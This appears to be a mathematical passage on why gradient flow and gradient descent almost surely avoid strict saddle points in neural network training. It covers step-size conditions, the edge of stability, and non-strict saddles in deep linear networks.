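The minima have ab₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. The other critical points form the line (0, 0, s), where s is any real number. Each has loss ½ and a Hessian with eigenvalues 0 and (s² ± √(s⁴ + 4))/2. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the line. The eigenvalue with the minus sign is always negative, so every point on the line is a strict saddle.

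Only a curve of starts leads to any one of these saddles, but there are uncountably many saddles, and together the curves sweep out a surface. This surface has a formula. Gradient flow conserves c = a² − b₁² − b₂². With k = √(1 + c²/4) − c/2 and S = a² + b₁² + b₂², a short calculation gives

d/dt (a + kb₁) = (√(1 + c²/4) − S/2)·(a + kb₁).

If a + kb₁ is zero at the start, it stays zero, and the path ends at a saddle. Otherwise it grows faster than every other combination of weights, and the path ends at a minimum. The starting points that lead to a saddle are therefore exactly those with a + kb₁ = 0. For given values of a and b₁ that are not both zero, this equation determines k, and therefore c, which leaves at most two possible values of b₂. The set of these starting points therefore has area but no volume.

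The starting point (−1, 0.5, 1.5) lies on the surface, with c = −1.5 and k = 2. From there the loss falls from 2.25 to ½ and the weights converge to the saddle (0, 0, 1.22). If a starts at −0.99, the weights converge to the minimum (0.70, 1.42, 0), and if it starts at −1.01, they converge to the minimum (−0.71, −1.41, 0). On the plane b₂ = 0 the surface reduces to the line a + b₁ = 0, as in the two-weight network.

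### Approaching saddles without converging

The theorem covers paths that converge to one particular saddle. Achour and colleagues distinguish this from two weaker cases. In one, the distance between the path and a set of saddles tends to zero. In the other, the path comes arbitrarily close to the set but may move away again. All three cases are equivalent for an isolated critical point.

They can differ when saddles form a curve. Add a third weight z to the Mexican hat function M and take the loss M(x, y) − ½z². Every point of the unit circle in the plane z = 0 is now a strict saddle, because the loss curves downwards along z. A path that starts on the spiral with z = 0 circles forever and approaches the whole circle without converging to any of its points. It leaves every small ball around every saddle again and again, so the trapping step does not apply to it. (In this example such paths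 still have measure zero, since z has to be exactly zero.)

If a loss satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality, every bounded gradient descent path converges to a single point. If its critical points are also all local minima or strict saddles, almost every start with a bounded path leads to a local minimum.

*Attention-based PCA* (2026) uses this result for gradient flow on an attention model. Its proof derives saddle avoidance from the loss being algebraic, but two continuous derivatives are enough. The algebraic form matters for proving convergence.

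### Where the idea comes from

Pemantle (1990), in *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations*, proved an early result of this kind for a particle that moves in random steps, where the n-th step is of order 1/n and the average direction depends on the particle's position. The particle cannot converge to an unstable equilibrium of the averaged motion if the noise pushes it in sufficiently many directions. Each step of this process is random, whereas under gradient flow only the starting point is.

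Goudou and Munier (2007), in *The gradient and heavy ball with friction dynamical systems*, applied the stable manifold idea to an optimisation method without noise. They showed that a ball rolling with friction λ on the graph of a Morse function L, following θ″ + λθ′ = −∇L(θ), converges to a local minimum from almost every initial position and velocity. Near a critical point, displacements along a direction of curvature −β grow as e^(μt), where μ is the positive root of μ² + λμ = β. With λ = β = 1 the rate is 0.62, compared with 1 under gradient flow, so the ball still leaves the saddle, but more slowly.

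They also wrote that the gradient method does not share this property, which is wrong for gradient flow on a coercive Morse function. Coercivity keeps the path bounded and the critical points are isolated, so the path converges to one of them. Every critical point that is not a local minimum has a direction of negative curvature, so by the theorem the path converges to a local minimum from almost every starting point. They are right that gradient flow cannot cross a saddle once it has reached one, but almost no path ends at one.

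Lee and co-authors brought the idea into optimisation in 2016 with a result on gradient descent, and Bah and colleagues extended it to gradient flow in 2019. The loss of a ReLU network lacks the second derivatives that the centre-stable argument requires, so *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (2022) adapts the argument to shallow ReLU networks.

He and colleagues use the gradient flow theorem to explain what a two-layer network learns. The network receives two elements of a finite group, for example two numbers to add modulo 15, and has to output their product in the group. Each hidden unit has two input vectors and one output vector, all of which stay at length 1 during the first stage of training. The theorem applies to an approximate loss that is accurate while the network's outputs are small. From almost every random start, each unit ends up responding to a single irreducible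 representation of the group, which for modular addition means a single frequency.

Most of the proof deals with the other critical points. He and colleagues show that many of them are strict saddles, including all those at which a unit mixes several representations in a balance that looks stable. They handle the rest differently, by showing that a unit can converge to them only if its three vectors start with equal norms in every representation, and such starts have measure zero. This condition resembles the one in the two-weight network, where a path can reach the saddle only if a² = b² at the start.

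### Symmetric starting points

If the starting weights are drawn from a distribution with a density over the whole weight space, the theorem implies that gradient descent has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle, as Hardt and Simchowitz (2018) note in *Course Notes for EE227C (Spring 2018)*. A start chosen by a simple rule can be in the exceptional set, as zero weights are in the two-weight network. Achour and colleagues show that zero weights are a saddle in every linear network with two or more layers, provided the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets is not zero.

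If two hidden units in a layer have the same incoming and the same outgoing weights, swapping them changes nothing, so they receive the same gradient and remain identical throughout training. The network then behaves like a smaller one.

Consider a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained to copy its input. Its loss is ½‖W₂W₁ − I‖², where I is the identity matrix. If all eight weights start at the same number w, they stay equal and follow

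dw/dt = w(1 − 4w²).

Therefore w converges to ½ from any positive starting value. From w = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.96 to 0.5 and stops there, because two identical units can only produce a matrix of rank one, and no such matrix is closer to I than the one at w = ½. But the minimum loss is zero, for example at W₁ = W₂ = I.

The point where all weights equal ½ is a strict saddle. Raise the diagonal weights of both matrices by δ and lower the others by δ, and the loss becomes ½(1 − 4δ²)², which falls as δ moves away from zero and reaches zero at δ = ½. If the eight weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian, gradient descent avoids converging to a strict saddle with probability one, which is how the theorem justifies random initialisation.

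Networks are often initialized by drawing the connection weights at random and setting every bias to zero. These starting points lie in a subspace of measure zero, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, although they may still avoid the saddles. In the two-weight network, setting b = 0 and drawing a at random leads to a minimum with probability one, because the line b = 0 meets the exceptional line a + b = 0 only at the origin. Adding a small Gaussian random number to every weight and bias makes the theorem apply to any initialization.

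### Passing close to a saddle

A path that doesn't converge to a saddle can still pass close to it and be delayed there. In the two-weight network, the path from (1, −0.999999) comes within 0.0014 of the origin, where the loss is almost exactly ½, before it turns towards a minimum. The value of u starts at 10^(−6) and grows roughly as e^t near the saddle, so the path takes about 14 units of time to get away. The closer the start is to the exceptional line, the longer the delay, with no upper limit. The theorem concerns the limit as time goes to infinity, and Hardt and Simchowitz warn that saddles can slow gradient descent considerably even from natural random starts.

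## From continuous flow to finite steps

The proof that gradient flow avoids strict saddles traces the flow backwards, from the neighbourhood of a saddle to the starting points. Gradient descent replaces the flow with the map

G(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ),

which may have no inverse. Several starts can land on the same point, and sometimes a whole region does. Finite steps can also raise the loss, and then the length argument no longer shows that the weights settle anywhere.

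### Starts that land on a saddle

In the two-weight network, the error is e = ab − 1. One gradient descent step multiplies a + b by 1 − ηe and a − b by 1 + ηe, so a + b becomes zero in a single step whenever e = 1/η. With η = 0.1, this happens on the curve ab = 11. For example, one step takes the point (4, 2.75) on this curve to (1.25, −1.25), and gradient descent then converges to the saddle at the origin. Gradient flow from (4, 2.75) converges to the minimum (2.92, 0.34) instead.

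Under gradient flow, only the line a = −b leads to the saddle. Under gradient descent, part of the curve ab = 11 also leads there, as do the points that reach this part in one step, two steps and so on. These points form countably many curves with zero total area, so a random start still misses them with probability 1.

With other losses, the map can send a whole region to a single point. One example is the one-weight loss of Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, which equals ½θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 for |θ| ≤ 2 and θ² elsewhere. When |θ| > 2, one step multiplies θ by 1 − 2η. This factor is zero at η = 0.5, so every such start lands on the local maximum at 0. The loss has minima at ±√3, where its value is 3.5 and its curvature is 12.

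At η = 0.5, almost every start between −2 and 2 also ends on the local maximum at 0. One step takes θ in this interval to θ(4 − θ²), so 1 goes to 3, outside the interval, and then to 0. Some starts stay inside for a while, but the map stretches the parts of the interval that stay inside by a factor of more than 3, and at most two points in those parts map to any given point other than 0. The set of starts still inside therefore shrinks in length by at least a third with every step.

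| Step size η | Run from θ = 3 | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 0, 0, … | the local maximum at 0 |
| 0.25 | 3, 1.5, 2.06, 1.03, 2.03, … | alternates between values approaching 1 and 2 |
| 0.1 | 3, 2.4, 1.92, 1.66, 1.74, … | the minimum at 1.73 |

At η = 0.25 the map is non-singular and the run avoids the maximum, but it doesn't converge. The loss ends up alternating between about 5.5 and 4.

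This example's second derivative jumps at ±2, but the same problem can occur with a smooth loss. Musat and Boumal construct an infinitely differentiable loss on the plane that equals ½(x² − y²) within distance 1 of the origin and ½(x² + y²) beyond distance 2. With η = 1, one step moves every starting point beyond distance 2 to the origin, which is a strict saddle.

### Step sizes below the inverse of the curvature

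The first theorems excluded such collapses by limiting the curvature. Suppose every eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between −K and K at every setting of the weights. This is the same as requiring the gradient to be Lipschitz with constant K, meaning that the gradients at two points never differ by more than K times the distance between the points. If two starts x and y landed on the same point, then

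‖x − y‖ = η‖∇L(x) − ∇L(y)‖ ≤ ηK‖x − y‖.

For η < 1/K this forces x = y. The derivative of the map is I − ηH, where H is the Hessian. Its eigenvalues are 1 − ηλ for each eigenvalue λ of H, and all are positive, so the map has a smooth inverse and the proof for gradient flow carries over. At a strict saddle with curvature −β in some direction, each step multiplies a small displacement in that direction by 1 + ηβ, which is above 1 for every step size.

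The 2016 theorem of Lee and colleagues rests on these assumptions. In *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, Panageas and Piliouras allowed saddles that are not isolated and required the bound only on an open convex region that gradient descent never leaves, instead of on the whole space. The two groups then worked together, and Lee and colleagues (2017) showed that it is enough for det(I − ηH) to be non-zero everywhere. Their version also covers other methods, such as coordinate descent, which updates only some of the weights at a time.

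Network losses do not have bounded curvature. In the two-weight network, the sharpness at the minimum (k, 1/k) is k² + 1/k², which has no upper limit, so there is no finite bound K and no step size below 1/K. The alternative of finding an invariant region is also hard to use. No ball around the origin is invariant, because one step from (R, 0) leads to (R, ηR), which is farther from the origin.

Cross-entropy losses can also have unbounded curvature. For example, log(1 + e^(−ab)) has curvature k²/4 in the direction of b at the point (k, 0). Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar note that the Lipschitz condition fails for deep ReLU networks with cross-entropy and almost never holds for neural networks. Some recent theorems for other methods still assume it. For example, *Randomized Coordinate Gradient Descent Almost Surely Escapes Strict Saddle Points* (Chen, Li and Li, 2025) requires a bounded Hessian,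 a step size below the inverse of that bound, and saddles where the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues.

### Almost every step size is safe

Musat and Boumal remove the bound on the curvature. They start from a 1987 theorem of Ponomarev, that a continuously differentiable map is non-singular exactly when its derivative matrix is invertible at almost every point. Near a point where the matrix is invertible, the map has a smooth local inverse, which maps sets of measure zero to sets of measure zero. Countably many such neighbourhoods cover all the points where the matrix is invertible, and the remaining points have measure zero by assumption.

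For gradient descent the matrix is I − ηH(θ). The rest of the argument takes four steps.

1. Fix the weights θ and let η vary. The determinant of I − ηH(θ) is the product of the factors 1 − ηλᵢ, where the λᵢ are the n curvatures at θ. This is a polynomial in η of degree at most n, and it equals 1 at η = 0, so at most n values of η make it zero.
2. Collect all the pairs (θ, η) with zero determinant into a set S, which lies in a space of n + 1 dimensions. A line along which only η varies meets S in at most n points, and these have no length.
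3. By Fubini's theorem, the volume of a set is the integral of the sizes of its slices, whichever way one slices it. The slices along η all have length zero, so S has no volume. The slices at fixed η must then have no volume either, except for a set of step sizes of measure zero.
4. For every other step size, the determinant is non-zero at almost every θ, so the map is non-singular.

In the one-weight example, the curvature is 2 at every point beyond ±2. The pairs (θ, η) with zero determinant therefore include the two half-lines where η = 0.5 and |θ| > 2. These half-lines have infinite length but no area in the (θ, η) plane. Any change to η from 0.5, however small, makes the map non-singular.

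The usual version of the centre-stable manifold theorem requires the map to be invertible near the saddle, which fails when 1/η equals one of the saddle's positive curvatures. This happens in the two-weight network with η = 1, where the two factors at the origin are 0 and 2. Musat and Boumal use a 1977 version by Hirsch, Pugh and Shub that does not require invertibility.

For every twice continuously differentiable loss and almost every step size η > 0, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle has measure zero. The step size can be arbitrarily large, and the loss may rise along the way.

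"Almost every" does not certify any particular step size, such as 0.01. For some losses no step size is an exception. In the two-weight network the determinant is

1 − η(a² + b²) − η²(3ab − 1)(ab − 1),

which is a non-zero polynomial in a and b for every η > 0. The points where it vanishes therefore have no area. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, prove the same for all linear networks with squared error, assuming that the inputs span the input space.

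Their more general theorem, which covers every step size and every analytic loss with at least one non-constant Hessian eigenvalue, is false as stated. The loss ½x² + cos y is a counterexample. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −cos y, the second of which varies, but at η = 1 the gradient descent map sends the whole plane onto the line x = 0, so it is singular.

### Line search

Many optimisation programs choose a new step size at each iteration. The standard backtracking method starts with a step size η₀ and repeatedly multiplies it by a fixed factor τ < 1 until the loss falls by at least rη‖∇L‖², where r is a constant between 0 and 1. The chosen step size can jump when the weights change slightly, so the update map is discontinuous and the centre-stable manifold theorem does not apply to it.

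The only change Musat and Boumal make is to start the search from the last accepted step size, instead of η₀, when the gradient norm is below a threshold ε. If the weights converge to a saddle, the gradient norm eventually stays below ε, and from then on the step size can only shrink or stay the same. Every sufficiently small step passes the test, so the step size eventually stops shrinking, and the method becomes ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size.

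The path before that moment may have used any of the step sizes η₀, τη₀, τ²η₀ and so on. Because there are countably many of them, all the corresponding maps are non-singular for almost every η₀. Tracing the path back through every possible sequence of these maps then gives a countable union of measure-zero sets of starting points. The modified method therefore avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point, for almost every η₀.

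### Networks with kinks

The theorem of Musat and Boumal applies directly to networks with smooth activations such as GELU. ReLU networks need another argument, which Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar gave in October 2025 for networks of fully connected, convolutional and softmax attention layers with piecewise analytic activations. They proved that the update is non-singular for any dataset, any analytic loss function and almost every step size. Their theorem also holds for the loss on any subset of the examples, so it covers training on random mini-batches.

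The main step is to show that the loss is analytic outside a set of weights of measure zero. This needs proof because composing two functions that are analytic almost everywhere can give one that isn't. For example, a function on the plane could equal a nowhere differentiable function g(x) on the line y = 0 and be zero elsewhere. It is analytic almost everywhere, but composing it with the map x ↦ (x, 0) gives g, which is analytic nowhere.

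Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar avoid this by going through the network layer by layer. If the earlier layers output a non-zero vector z on some training input, varying the next weight matrix W moves Wz in every direction, so Wz lands on a kink only for a measure-zero set of matrices. If z is zero throughout a region of weights, the next layer's output is constant there. The only remaining weights lie on the boundaries of such regions, which have measure zero.

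The method fails for recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every time step, although Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar conjecture that the result still holds.

Besides non-singularity, Musat and Boumal's saddle-avoidance theorem requires the update map to be continuously differentiable near the saddle, but a ReLU network can have critical points on its kinks. Without second derivatives, the local part of the argument can fail. Musat and Boumal cite once-differentiable functions, due to Davis and Drusvyatskiy, on which gradient descent converges from a set of positive measure to a critical point with a direction of quadratic decrease. So the October 2025 theorem establishes condition 4 for ReLU networks, but saddle avoidance follows from it only at saddles away from the kinks.

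Gradient descent on a ReLU network can also stop early at a local minimum, which the theorem permits. The two-weight network with a ReLU between its weights has constant loss ½ where a < 0, so every point in this region is a local minimum. At η = 0.1, one step from (0.05, −1) leads to (−0.055, −0.995), inside the region, and the weights never move again.

### When the weights converge

With finite steps, gradient descent can diverge even on the two-weight network. At η = 0.1, the start (5, 5) leads to (−7, −7), then to (26.6, 26.6), and the weights keep growing. The same happens from every start close enough to (5, 5), so the set of diverging starts has positive measure.

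Absil, Mahony and Andrews identified what the length argument needs when the steps are finite. Each step must lower the loss by at least a fixed fraction σ > 0 of the gradient norm times the distance moved:

L(θₖ) − L(θₖ₊₁) ≥ σ · ‖∇L(θₖ)‖ · ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖.

The convergence result also requires that the weights stay the same whenever the loss does, which holds for gradient descent under the condition above. If the loss is analytic, the weights then either converge to a single point or grow without limit.

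The proof follows the one for gradient flow. Write zₖ for the loss at step k minus its limit. The function z^(1−p) is concave, so near a limit point

zₖ^(1−p) − zₖ₊₁^(1−p) ≥ (1−p) · zₖ^(−p) · (zₖ − zₖ₊₁) ≥ σc(1−p) · ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖.

The second inequality combines the descent condition with the Łojasiewicz inequality. Adding up all the steps bounds the total distance by z₀^(1−p)/(σc(1−p)), which is the gradient-flow bound divided by σ.

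The step size enters through the descent lemma. If no curvature along the step exceeds K in size, then

L(θ − η∇L) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηK/2) · ‖∇L(θ)‖².

The condition of Absil and colleagues therefore holds with σ = 1 − ηK/2 whenever η < 2/K. If the set of weights with loss at most L(θ₀) is bounded, as it is with weight decay, K can be the largest absolute curvature on that set. To leave the set, a step would have to pass through a point with loss L(θ₀), but the descent lemma applies up to that point and implies that the loss there is below L(θ₀). The weights therefore stay in the set, and the same K works for the whole run.

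The permitted step size η depends on the starting point, because a higher starting loss gives a larger sublevel set and usually a larger Lipschitz constant K for the gradient on that set. If every critical point other than the local minima is a strict saddle, then for almost every fixed η, gradient descent converges to a local minimum from almost every starting point that satisfies η < 2/K.

With line search, the initial step size η₀ no longer has to depend on the starting point. Musat and Boumal show that for an analytic loss, their method either converges or leaves every bounded region, for any η₀ and any start. For almost every η₀ and almost every start, if the method converges, its limit is a critical point without negative curvature.

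For linear networks, Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege found step-size limits that guarantee convergence, without using the descent lemma. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar point out that these limits are not tight, since runs with larger steps often converge too.

### Minima that repel

Near a minimum with curvature λ in some direction, each step multiplies a small displacement in that direction by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights jump from one side of the minimum to the other and move further away each time. The same kind of instability occurs at saddles, and the theorem of Musat and Boumal covers every fixed point of the map that is unstable in this sense. For almost every η, gradient descent therefore almost never converges to a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. In the one-weight example, the minima have sharpness 12, so they repel at η = 0.25, where 2/η is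 8, and attract at η = 0.1, where 2/η is 20.

At a minimum of the two-weight network, the sharpness is a² + b², and the minimum can attract gradient descent only if this is at most 2/η. With η = 0.1, the minima that meet this condition are the points (a, 1/a) with |a| between 0.22 and 4.47. Since a² + b² is at least 2 on the curve ab = 1, no minimum is stable once η exceeds 1. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove that, if the inputs span the input space, every linear network with squared error has such a threshold, above which gradient descent converges to a minimum from almost no starting point.

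Above the threshold, the weights can settle into a cycle instead. At η = 1.1, runs that start close enough to (1, 1) end up alternating between (1.12, 1.12) and (0.81, 0.81), with losses of about 0.03 and 0.06.

At smaller step sizes, a run that leaves a sharp minimum can find a flatter one. For example, suppose η = 0.1 and the run starts at (5, 0.21), which is 0.01 away from the minimum (5, 0.2). The sharpness there is 25.04, above the limit of 20. At first each step multiplies the error ab − 1 by about −1.5. After 12 steps the loss has risen from 0.001 to 8.4, and the larger weight has begun to shrink noticeably. The oscillation dies out within about ten more steps, and the run converges to (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8. Gradient flow from the same start would have converged to a nearby sharp minimum.

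### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness while training real networks. They trained one of these, a fully connected tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images at every step. With squared error and the small step size 2/600, the sharpness rose for almost the whole run but stayed below 600, the limit for that step size.

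With η = 0.01 the limit is 200. The sharpness rose to this value, and the weights then began to oscillate with growing amplitude along the direction of greatest curvature. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. It did not diverge, but fluctuated from step to step while still falling over long stretches, and the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. In another run they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off at the new limit.

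Avoiding this regime is possible but slow. With cross-entropy, the tanh network took 3,700 steps to train at a step size that kept the sharpness below 2/η, compared with 1,000 at a larger one. For a VGG image classifier, the sharpness under gradient flow rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so keeping it below 2/η along the whole path would require a step size of less than 0.0009.

In these runs the loss rises repeatedly, so the descent condition fails and the theorem of Absil and colleagues does not apply. Saddle avoidance still applies to the tanh network because it doesn't require the loss to fall. If such a run converges, the limit is almost surely a critical point with no negative curvature and a sharpness of at most 2/η.

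Whether it converges is a separate question, and so far there are proofs only for simple models. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, studies losses of the form ℓ(ab), where a and b are two weights and ℓ has a minimum at z\*. The condition is that

α = 3ℓ‴(z\*)² − ℓ″″(z\*)·ℓ″(z\*)

is positive. If so, and if η is small, gradient descent converges from starts near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η. The product ab first settles into an oscillation around z\*. Successive slopes of ℓ then have opposite signs, which makes a² + b² shrink a little every two steps. The sharpness falls with it until it is just below 2/η, and the oscillation dies out. Gan's formula for the final sharpness is

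2/η − 3ℓ″(z\*)⁴·η/α,

up to smaller terms. For the cross-entropy of a classifier that sees the same input once with each label, ℓ″ is ½ and α is ⅛ at the minimum, which gives 2/η − 1.5η. At η = 0.1 this is 19.85, against a limit of 20.

The theorem does not cover the running example, because α is zero for the squared error ½(z − 1)². This is consistent with the run from (5, 0.21), which ended far below the limit instead of just under it. According to Gan, *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) proves convergence for losses of the form (ab − c)² in this regime. For least-squares problems with more weights than the data determine, *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves convergence to a global minimum from starts close to the set of minima where the sharpness is slightly above 2/η.

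All these proofs assume that the sharpness starts only slightly above the limit. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work that documents cycles and chaos further above it. In a ReLU network with two weights, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar found that longer cycles appeared and shorter ones became unstable as the step size increased.

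## Saddles without negative curvature

The proof that gradient flow or gradient descent avoids a saddle requires a direction of negative curvature. The Hessian has no such direction at a non-strict saddle, so the number of starting points that lead there depends on the higher derivatives of the loss. It varies by network, from almost none to a large share.

### A one-weight network that fails half the time

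Take a network with a single weight w and the activation z³, and train it on input 1 with target 1. Its loss is

L(w) = ½(w³ − 1)²,

and gradient flow moves the weight by

dw/dt = 3w²(1 − w³).

The critical points are w = 1, which is the global minimum, and w = 0, where the slope and the curvature are both zero. Near zero the loss is about ½ − w³, which keeps falling as w rises through zero, so w = 0 is not a minimum. But the velocity is zero there, so a path from any negative start converges to 0 and never gets past it. Starting from w = −1, for example, the loss falls from 2 to ½.

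Only the strict-saddle condition fails here. The loss is a polynomial that grows in both directions, which keeps the weight bounded, and the flow is reversible. If the starting weight is drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, gradient flow fails to reach the minimum half the time.

Finite steps help only a little. With η = 0.1, every start between about −1.2 and 0 moves towards zero without crossing it, and a standard normal start lands in this interval 39% of the time. A start further out can jump across zero. From −1.25, the first step goes to 0.13, and the run then converges to 1.

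Adding a trainable output weight v does not fix the network either. The loss ½(vw³ − 1)² has non-strict saddles wherever w = 0 and v ≠ 0, and gradient flow conserves 3v² − w². From (v, w) = (1, −1) this quantity is 2, so v can never reach zero and change sign, and the weights converge to (0.82, 0) with loss ½. The weights also converge to a saddle from any other start where v and w have opposite signs and |w| < √3·|v|, which holds for a third of Gaussian starts.

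### How three separate weights escape

The three-weight network, with loss ½(abc − 1)², reduces to the cubic network on the line a = b = c = s, where its loss is ½(s³ − 1)². A path that starts on this line stays on it, so the path from (−1, −1, −1) ends at the origin. Off the line, the three weights can change sign at different times.

The critical points that are not minima are those with at least two weights equal to zero, so they form the three coordinate axes. At (0, 0, s) the Hessian has eigenvalues s, 0 and −s, so every point on the axes except the origin is a strict saddle.

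The flow conserves a² − b² and b² − c². If a path converges to a point where a and b are both zero, then a² − b² must have started at zero, and the same holds for the other pairs. So a path can fail to reach a minimum only if two of its three weights start with the same absolute value. These starting points lie on six planes, which have zero volume. The paths are also bounded. If one weight grew without limit, the fixed differences would force the other two to do the same, and the product abc would grow too, but the falling loss keeps abc bounded. Almost every starting point therefore leads to a global minimum, even though condition 3 fails.

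The origin attracts only four rays, on which the weights have equal absolute values and a negative product. If the product starts negative and one weight has a smaller absolute value than the other two, that weight changes sign, because the conserved differences keep the other two away from zero. For example, the path from (−1, −1, −0.99) ends at about (−1.003, −1.003, 0.993). In the cubic network, all three factors are the same weight, so no factor can turn positive before the others.

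This argument works for linear networks of any depth with one weight per layer. It does not extend directly to wider layers.

### Deep linear networks

A linear network with N weight matrices has squared loss ½‖W_N···W₁X − Y‖², where the columns of X and Y are the training inputs and targets. If all the weights are zero, the output stays zero until all N matrices have changed, so the first term that lowers the loss has degree N. This term is quadratic when N = 2, which makes the saddle strict, but when N ≥ 3 the Hessian at zero has no negative eigenvalue.

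In 2016 Kenji Kawaguchi proved, under mild conditions on the data, that every local minimum of a deep linear network's loss is global, and that non-strict saddles appear when the network has three or more layers. He also proved that a saddle must be strict if a product of the weight matrices satisfies a rank condition, which Chitour and colleagues later weakened. *The Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, by Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, classifies all the critical points as global minima, strict saddles or non-strict saddles. According to Wendin and Altafini, deep linear losses have infinitely many saddles of both kinds.

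A three-layer network with 2 × 2 matrices shows how the two kinds of saddle differ. The network's input is the identity matrix, and its target is diag(2, 1).

| All three matrices | Output | Loss | Type of critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 1) | 2 | strict saddle |
| diag(1.26, 0) | diag(2, 0) | ½ | non-strict saddle |
| diag(1.26, 1) | diag(2, 1) | 0 | global minimum |

At diag(1.26, 0) the network has learned only the larger entry of the target, which is the best a rank-one matrix can do. Raising the three lower-right entries together to s changes the loss to ½(s³ − 1)², so the point is a saddle of the same cubic type as the origin of the three-weight network. At diag(0, 1) the network has learned only the smaller entry, and the loss has negative curvature in a direction that changes off-diagonal entries of the first and third matrices.

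Bah and colleagues proved that from almost every start, gradient flow ends at a point where the product of the matrices has the lowest loss among matrices of some rank k. This rules out diag(0, 1) as an end point but not diag(2, 0), because the theorem doesn't specify k. Chitour and colleagues conjecture that almost every start leads to a global minimum for almost every dataset, at any depth. They prove this for one hidden layer and identify saddles whose Hessians have no negative eigenvalues as the obstacle in deeper networks.

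The conservation law for deep linear networks removes part of this obstacle. The conserved matrices W_(j+1)ᵀW_(j+1) − W_jW_jᵀ are zero when all the weights are zero, so only a measure-zero set of starting points can converge to the zero-weight saddle. The law does not exclude convergence to non-strict saddles with non-zero weights, because the conserved matrices can be non-zero there.

### Blowing up the saddle

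Achour and colleagues' method needs no conserved quantity. It replaces the saddle with a sphere of directions, on which the flow has ordinary unstable points.

Write the weights near a saddle θ\* as θ\* + r·u, where r is the distance from the saddle and u is a direction of length 1. Let P be the leading polynomial of the loss, meaning the lowest-order part of its Taylor series after the constant, and let k be its degree. For the three-weight network, the loss is ½ − abc + ½(abc)², so P = −abc and k = 3. Let p be the restriction of P to the unit sphere. Up to terms that are smaller by a factor of r, gradient flow becomes

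dr/dt = −k·r^(k−1)·p(u) and du/dt = −r^(k−2)·∇p(u).

Both velocities vanish as r tends to zero. Dividing both by r^(k−2) changes the speed along each path but not its shape, and gives

dr/ds = −k·r·p(u) and du/ds = −∇p(u).

These equations are still defined at r = 0, where the direction u follows the gradient flow of p on the sphere and is stationary at the critical points u\* of p.

Near a rest point, r grows at the rate −k·p(u\*), and a small change of direction grows at the rate −λ, where λ is the curvature of p along that change. If p(u\*) is negative, the path moves away from the saddle. If p(u\*) is zero or positive, the rest point is still unstable as long as p has negative curvature in some direction there. Achour and colleagues call a saddle *weakly strict* if p has negative curvature in some direction at every critical point u\* with p(u\*) ≥ 0. Every strict saddle is weakly strict.

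At the origin of the three-weight network, p has 14 critical points.

| Directions u\* | Number | p(u\*) | Curvatures of p | Distance from the saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal sizes, positive product | 4 | −0.19 | 1.15, 1.15 | grows |
| equal sizes, negative product | 4 | 0.19 | −1.15, −1.15 | shrinks |
| along an axis | 6 | 0 | 1, −1 | constant to first order |

The four directions with a negative product are the four rays into the origin. Along them r shrinks, but any error in the direction grows twice as fast as r shrinks, so neighbouring paths turn away. The cubic network has only one weight, so its sphere consists of the two points −1 and +1, and p(−1) is 1. A path that enters the origin along −1 has no neighbouring direction to turn to, so the saddle is not weakly strict.

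The proof also requires the critical points of p to be isolated. Achour and colleagues call such a saddle *tamed*. As a path converges to the saddle, its direction comes close to the critical points of p. If these are isolated, the direction must settle near one of them. The whole path then stays near a single rest point, where the centre-stable manifold theorem applies. If the critical points form a curve, the direction might drift along it.

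One theorem states that for a smooth loss, the starting points from which gradient flow converges to any tamed, weakly strict saddle have measure zero. For a real-analytic loss and a bounded, connected component of such saddles, the starting points of all paths that come arbitrarily close to the component also have measure zero. Both results concern gradient flow, not gradient descent with finite steps.

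The method is useful when the flow no longer conserves the differences of squares. This happens if we put a tanh after each of the first two weights, so that the output is c·tanh(b·tanh(a)). Because tanh(z) is z plus terms of order z³, the leading polynomial at the origin is still −abc. The origin is therefore tamed and weakly strict, and almost no starting point leads to it.

Achour and colleagues conjecture that analytic losses do not need the tameness condition. Strict saddles give some support for this. If a strict saddle has the same curvature in two directions, the critical points of p include a circle, so the saddle is not tamed, yet almost every path avoids it. The second part of the conjecture, about arbitrary compact sets of critical points on a compact space, cannot hold as written because such a set may consist of minima. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted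 the main part.

A proof would help less with deep linear networks than Achour and colleagues expect. They state that zero weights are a weakly strict saddle in every linear network whose inputs and targets are correlated. This is true for the three-weight network but false for four weights, where P = −abcd. Near the direction (1, 0, 0, 0), the function p is about −bcd, so its value and all its curvatures at that direction are zero and the saddle is not weakly strict. Their proof uses a lemma that assumes at least one non-zero curvature, but they never check this assumption. With three layers and two or more units in a hidden layer, tameness also fails, because rotating the hidden units leaves the output unchanged and turns each isolated critical point into a curve.

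The directions in which paths leave a degenerate saddle also affect what a network learns first. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study networks with small initial weights, which start training close to the saddle at the origin. They show that in the best escape direction, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are biased toward low rank, with one singular value larger than all the others.

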